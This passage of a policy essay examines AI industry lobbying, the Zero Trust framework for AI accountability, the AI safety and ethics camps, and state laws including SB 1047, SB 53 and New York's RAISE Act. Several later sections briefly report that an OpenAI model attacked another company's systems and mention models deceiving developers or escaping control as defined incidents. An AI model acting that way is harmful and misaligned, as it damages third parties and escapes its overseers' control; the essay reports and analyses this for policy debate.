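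In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss. They described companies warning that regulation would make the US lose its race with China, and steering debates into technical detail that officials could not follow. One expert worried that announcements such as the White House commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. This objection to voluntary commitments is subtler than the lack of penalties, because even a company that keeps its promise may benefit if lawmakers copy that promise instead of adopting something stricter. In 13 interviews, experts also identified direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners.

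Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although critics of AI regulation often accuse large firms of wanting strict rules to shut out smaller ones. The experts' view of the danger was therefore closer to Gill's than to that of those critics. But most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

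The study cannot establish how much influence the industry had. It relies on the opinions of a small group of experts, recruited partly through referrals and convenience, and the table of channels may have prompted some of their answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about what the public interest requires will disagree about when lobbying has become capture. Wei and colleagues also cite harder figures, which show that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them. These figures measure how much effort the industry put into lobbying, but not whether it succeeded.

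### The 99–1 vote

The industry's allies supported the state-law moratorium, a proposed ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. A second attempt to limit state laws failed in Congress the same year, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributed both failures to bipartisan opposition. The vote would have been strong evidence against Gill if she had meant that technology companies usually get what they want from Congress.

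A weaker version of her claim is still plausible. The industry may be good at stopping legislation but bad at passing it. Blocking a bill usually takes less influence than passing one, because a bill can die in committee or never get a floor vote. The moratorium's supporters needed Congress to act, and they faced the same difficulty as the supporters of privacy law. Their defeat kept the state laws in force but left the country without a federal AI law. The weaker claim would explain this record, but so would ordinary deadlock in Congress.

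### Election spending in 2026

Accountable Tech had closed before the 2026 midterm campaign, in which AI companies and investors spent heavily. Four of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study had already named donations as an important channel of influence. One cited a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to misguided regulation. In February 2026 the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The network planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who favoured lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A spending tracker run by the technology newsletter Citation Needed shows $80.8 million raised and $37.6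 million spent.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which, according to WYSU (2026), opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. In an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a spokesman said the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy. By late June, the groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, while their opponents had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

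This split makes it hard to treat the industry as a single lobby. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation. It may also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors bear the same costs. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study attributed this motive to large companies in general. The motive matters less than the resulting law, because a good law that happened to suit Anthropic would not meet the study's definition of capture.

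The spending won few close races. Cryptocurrency and AI companies together spent $250 million on the midterms (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election, having put $74.7 million into the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some would probably have lost anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress. Anger over data centres also helped the Democrats, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

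Election results show only part of what the money bought. Most of the races these groups entered were in safe seats, where a donor can hardly affect the result but may earn the winner's goodwill. Money can also frighten legislators out of proposing AI laws. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. Other legislators could see that writing such a law might attract well-funded opposition, and there is no record of the bills they were too afraid to introduce.

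### New attempts to override state laws

The campaign for a single national standard continued after its defeats in 2025. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that would shield AI companies from liability, according to a critical op-ed in Fortune (2026). In June members of Congress released a bipartisan framework that would create the first broad federal rules for AI while temporarily overriding many state laws, Fortune (2026) reported. There are decent reasons to want a federal standard, since complying with dozens of different laws is expensive and people in states that have none would gain protection. But if Congress replaced strong state laws with a weak federal one after heavy lobbying, that would be much closer to capture than anything in the Insight Forums.

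Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that technology executives had become regular visitors to Capitol Hill by that spring. Altman published a policy blueprint in April and met leaders of both parties in June. He also met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the leading AI companies and objected to the industry's election spending. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had committed to none of the senator's main requests. Altman returned for closed-door meetings later that summer, days after an OpenAI model had attacked another company's systems. A critic in *Common Dreams* urged Democrats to stop playing both sides.

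Semafor reported that OpenAI was meanwhile encouraging key states to pass identical laws, which would amount to a national standard without Congress. This could be a practical way to get binding rules while Congress is stuck, and it is consistent with what Altman asked for in 2023. But if several states adopted wording supplied by OpenAI, the company would have far more influence over the rules than it could have gained from a dinner with members of Congress.

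## Zero trust governance and the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC took the name of their Zero Trust framework from computer security. In older networks, anyone who gets past the outer defences can move fairly freely inside. In a zero trust network, no user or device is trusted implicitly because of its location or owner, as Borchert, Rose and colleagues explain in *NIST Special Publication 800-207*, a guide from the US standards agency. The network checks identity and permission before it opens a session.

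The three groups applied the idea to companies, which would earn no trust from a good reputation or a White House pledge and would have to show that a product was not harmful before releasing it. Ben Winters of EPIC, who helped write the framework, said the groups wanted to "flip the premise" that companies can regulate themselves, according to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*. The analogy is loose because no test of a chatbot's harmlessness is as quick or conclusive as a password check.

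The groups released the framework on 10 August 2023, the day before a public test of AI models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House had urged leading AI companies to take part. Accountable Tech's press release (2023) quotes Jesse Lehrich, Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Winters, but not Gill. Lehrich called it a "fiction" that AI was too complex and fast-moving to regulate. Gill's July statement had already included the framework's central demand, proof of safety before release.

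### The three principles

The first principle, to start by enforcing existing laws, repeated Accountable Tech's July advice to the White House. The FTC had already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data, and Accountable Tech and its partners thought this remedy could deter others. They wanted officials to support people suing over AI harms and to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI.

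Their next principle was to set bright-line rules, meaning prohibitions or duties that leave little room for interpretation. The framework would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Companies could collect sensitive personal data only where strictly necessary for a product the person had requested. The framework would also outlaw surveillance advertising, which Accountable Tech had long opposed.

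The most radical rule would have prohibited dominant cloud computing providers from owning or holding a beneficial interest in large-scale commercial AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the business of renting out the computers that large AI models need. The groups cited earlier US laws that separated railways, banks and telecoms companies from businesses that depended on them. Google would have had to choose between its cloud business and its AI models, and Microsoft between its cloud business and its stake in OpenAI. The groups expected this to slow the race to release unsafe products. It might not, because independent AI companies also compete to be first, and without a rich parent company they may need revenue sooner.

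The last principle puts the burden of proof on companies at every stage of a system's life. The groups modeled it partly on drug approval. A drug company tests a compound on animals, asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people, runs three phases of trials and then applies to sell it. About one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. The company must then monitor the drug, disclose side effects and apply again before making significant changes. An unapproved drug stays off the market by default, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

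The groups wrote that the comparison was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" and that AI regulation would have to be faster-moving and more elastic. Winters also told CyberScoop that they weren't endorsing a new regulator. Yet the framework refers to additional tests that regulators may require "before approval", without specifying who would give it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, enforces the law against discrimination at work but doesn't license software. Regulators could therefore start on the first principle immediately, but the last would probably need a new statute.

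### A hiring system before and after release

The framework mentions software that reads job applications and scores the candidates. It doesn't work through the details, but its rules make it fairly clear what a company selling such software would have to do.

The ban on fully automated hiring rules out software that hires or rejects people with no human involved. The groups didn't define "fully automated", so a vendor might try to avoid the ban by having a recruiter click to approve each batch of rejections. If recruiters make the decisions themselves, the vendor could seek approval, but it still couldn't use applicants' biometric data or infer their moods from video interviews.

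Before release, the vendor would have to document reasonably foreseeable harms and propose ways to reduce them. One such harm would be low scores for people whom illness had kept out of work. The vendor would also have to show that the software worked as advertised. Regulators could ask for more tests or for changes. Once they approved the software, a public version of its documentation would go into a federal database.

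After release, people would have to be able to find out that the software was scoring them, what main factors it used and whether they could ask for a human instead. The vendor would also handle complaints, report serious risks quickly and undergo the yearly independent audit.

The White House commitments would have required almost none of this. Few vendors of hiring software had signed them, and the July provisions on testing and reporting covered only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023. If a signer released such a model and a vendor built hiring software on it, the signer would have tested the model for bias and reported on its fairness, but nobody would have had to test the hiring software itself. Discrimination law already protected applicants, but an applicant the software wrongly rejected would have had to suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it. The framework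 would shift that work to the vendor.

### Whether companies could prove their systems harmless

Safety is much harder to prove for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug has a fixed composition and an intended use, so a trial can measure its effects on patients. People use a language model for everything from recipes to computer code, and its developer can't test every request. Even if testers find no dangerous answers, some may still exist. Taken literally, the burden of proof would keep every such model off the market.

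The framework's detailed provisions are milder than its headline. They refer to "reasonably foreseeable harms" and mitigation where possible. In the groups' account of drug regulation, a company must show that the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks, and it isn't liable for a doctor's negligence or a patient's misuse. A similar standard could work for language models, but someone would have to decide which harms are foreseeable, how much risk is tolerable and which tests count. AI companies now make those decisions in their own safety frameworks, and the three groups offered little guidance on how a regulator should make them.

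Approval could also favour large companies. The groups noted that drug makers spend billions of dollars a year on research and development, and they had criticised audits for overburdening small businesses, which compulsory testing could burden just as heavily. The framework has no exemption for small firms, although it would adjust duties to a company's role in the supply chain and tests to the type and maturity of the system. The cloud rule would hurt only the largest companies, but it was the rule Congress was least likely to pass, and those companies might well gain if Congress adopted the approval regime alone.

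### Between the two framings

People in the AI safety camp worry most about catastrophe or human extinction from advanced systems, while the AI ethics camp emphasises harms already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. In May 2023, as warnings of extinction went mainstream, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. In *AI Harms Are Already Here*, Haven and Burrell criticised the signatories of that year's open letter, which asked companies to pause work on more powerful systems, for assuming that the technology industry should set its own benchmarks.

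The Zero Trust framework mostly belongs with the ethics camp. It repeated Accountable Tech's complaint that industry leaders were using the threat of human extinction to delay accountability. But it also cited that threat to justify the comparison with drugs, stating that advanced systems could, according to their makers, do widespread harm immediately and "carry existential risk in the longer term".

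The two passages can be reconciled. Executives who believe their own warnings are building something they think could kill everyone, and those who don't are misleading the public. Either way, the public shouldn't take safety on trust, and companies should have to prove their claims before release. People who fear biased hiring software and people who fear an engineered pandemic can both support that rule.

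This is an interpretation of a text that three organisations wrote, and Gill is not known to have addressed the divide directly. In a mid-2023 email to supporters, she listed misinformation, conspiracy theories, propaganda and danger to children, but did not mention extinction. That October, in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), she praised testing before release and efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination in the same sentence.

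Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher who engages with both the AI safety and AI ethics camps, told TIME that their concerns sometimes compete but share solutions, including oversight and closer scrutiny of technology companies. Support for approval before release has also spread well beyond Gill's allies. In May 2026, more than 60 supporters of President Trump asked him to require government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

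Agreeing on who bears the burden of proof does not settle what they must prove. A regulator cannot use a test for racial bias to learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and an agency with few staff has to choose which risk to examine first.

### SB 1047 and the 2025 petition

Accountable Tech's campaigns over the next two years fit this interpretation, because it backed bills aimed at catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047 would have required third-party audits and safety testing before deployment. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, listed the dangers as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and automated crime. The bill would have done little for people rejected by biased hiring software.

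Accountable Tech collected more than 7,300 signatures for the bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Gill wrote in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) that Americans were "unconsenting guinea pigs" of an untested industry. She said AI tools were already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment, "with unknown potential for other catastrophic harms". This is the closest she is known to have come to joining the safety and ethics framings, though she still put present harms first.

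Anthony Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, campaigns on existential risk. Aguirre reacted much as Gill did, writing in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the companies lobbying against the bill believed "they should play by their own rules".

Newsom's reasons for the veto deserve more attention than Gill gave them. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to the bill applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. His approach is closer to the framework's treatment of hiring software than SB 1047 was. Gill attributed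 the veto to industry pressure, and Meta, OpenAI and Google had opposed the bill, but Newsom's argument has some force by her own organisation's standards.

The 2025 petition is weaker evidence that Accountable Tech bridged the camps. Accountable Tech joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, and the consumer group Public Citizen in opposing the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks (MacKenzie, 2025, *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*). Alison Rice, Accountable Tech's campaign director, called the moratorium "a gift to Big Tech". The petition's text, which Axios quoted in *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025), mentions online threats to young people, scams aimed at the elderly, and pressure on workers and creators. But the moratorium would have blocked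 laws on both automated decisions and advanced models, so both camps had reason to oppose it even if they agreed on nothing else.

### What became of the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also dealt with catastrophic risk. In a statement from Accountable Tech (2025), Gill praised it for requiring the largest developers to publish safety reports, report incidents and plan for "avoiding catastrophic disasters". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act also required an annual independent audit and banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Of the act's provisions, the release ban came closest to zero trust, but the state would still have had to show that a risk was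 unreasonable.

The technology industry opposed the bill. CCIA (2025), a trade association, complained that developers would be responsible for what other people did with their tools. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributed the changes to industry pressure.

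The version Hochul signed in March 2026 has no release ban, audit requirement or dedicated whistleblower protection. It cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Gill had praised the June 2025 bill, and Accountable Tech had closed before the rewrite.

Most of the changes aligned New York's law with California's SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 had also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying. The California law does protect whistleblowers, but it gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York allows 72 hours.

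Both laws partly turn company safety frameworks into legal duties. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If it breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the attorney general can sue. This largely answers the complaint that a broken promise carries no penalty of its own, though a $1 million penalty is small for a company above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

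But the company still decides how much risk its framework allows. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer could therefore replace its best-known safety promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it explained the change. Companies also don't have to wait for anyone to approve a new model. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener describes SB 53 as "trust, but verify", which fits both laws much better than "zero trust" does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

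In 2026 an OpenAI model attacked another company's systems. SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Such gaps may arise from how laws define incidents. In New York, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack would normally count only if it caused catastrophic damage or involved a model deceiving its developer. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General, 2026).

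New York's law has not yet faced this kind of test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit only in November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### What each camp could object

Someone worried about catastrophe could object that most of the framework doesn't address it. Bans on predictive policing and social scoring don't stop a general-purpose model from helping to build a weapon, and neither does discrimination law. The framework requires proof before release, but it doesn't identify the dangerous capabilities a developer should test for. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. Researchers who had helped introduce the term "frontier" AI wrote in Lawfare that many of the challenges stem from developing the most capable models as well as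 deploying them. They also saw shortcomings in self-regulation but focused on a much smaller set of systems. The groups could answer that the framework's burden of proof applies "throughout all stages of development", though they described few duties that apply before a product is ready to sell.

AI ethics advocates object that laws on catastrophic risk do not address most present harms. West said in August 2023, in an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, that companies asking for regulation tended to add a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that excluded everything they were already selling. The state laws do cover current models trained with enough computing power, but only for extreme dangers. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Hiring software could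 wrongly reject applicants for years without coming near that threshold. Neither law separates cloud providers from AI businesses or limits the personal data companies can collect.

EPIC, one of the three groups that wrote the framework, supported a different New York bill, the New York AI Act, which would regulate automated decisions about employment, education, housing and health care. EPIC (2025) welcomed the bill's passage in the state Senate in June 2025, a week before Gill praised the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act offered no remedy to an applicant whom software had unfairly rejected, so that applicant would have needed the New York AI Act.
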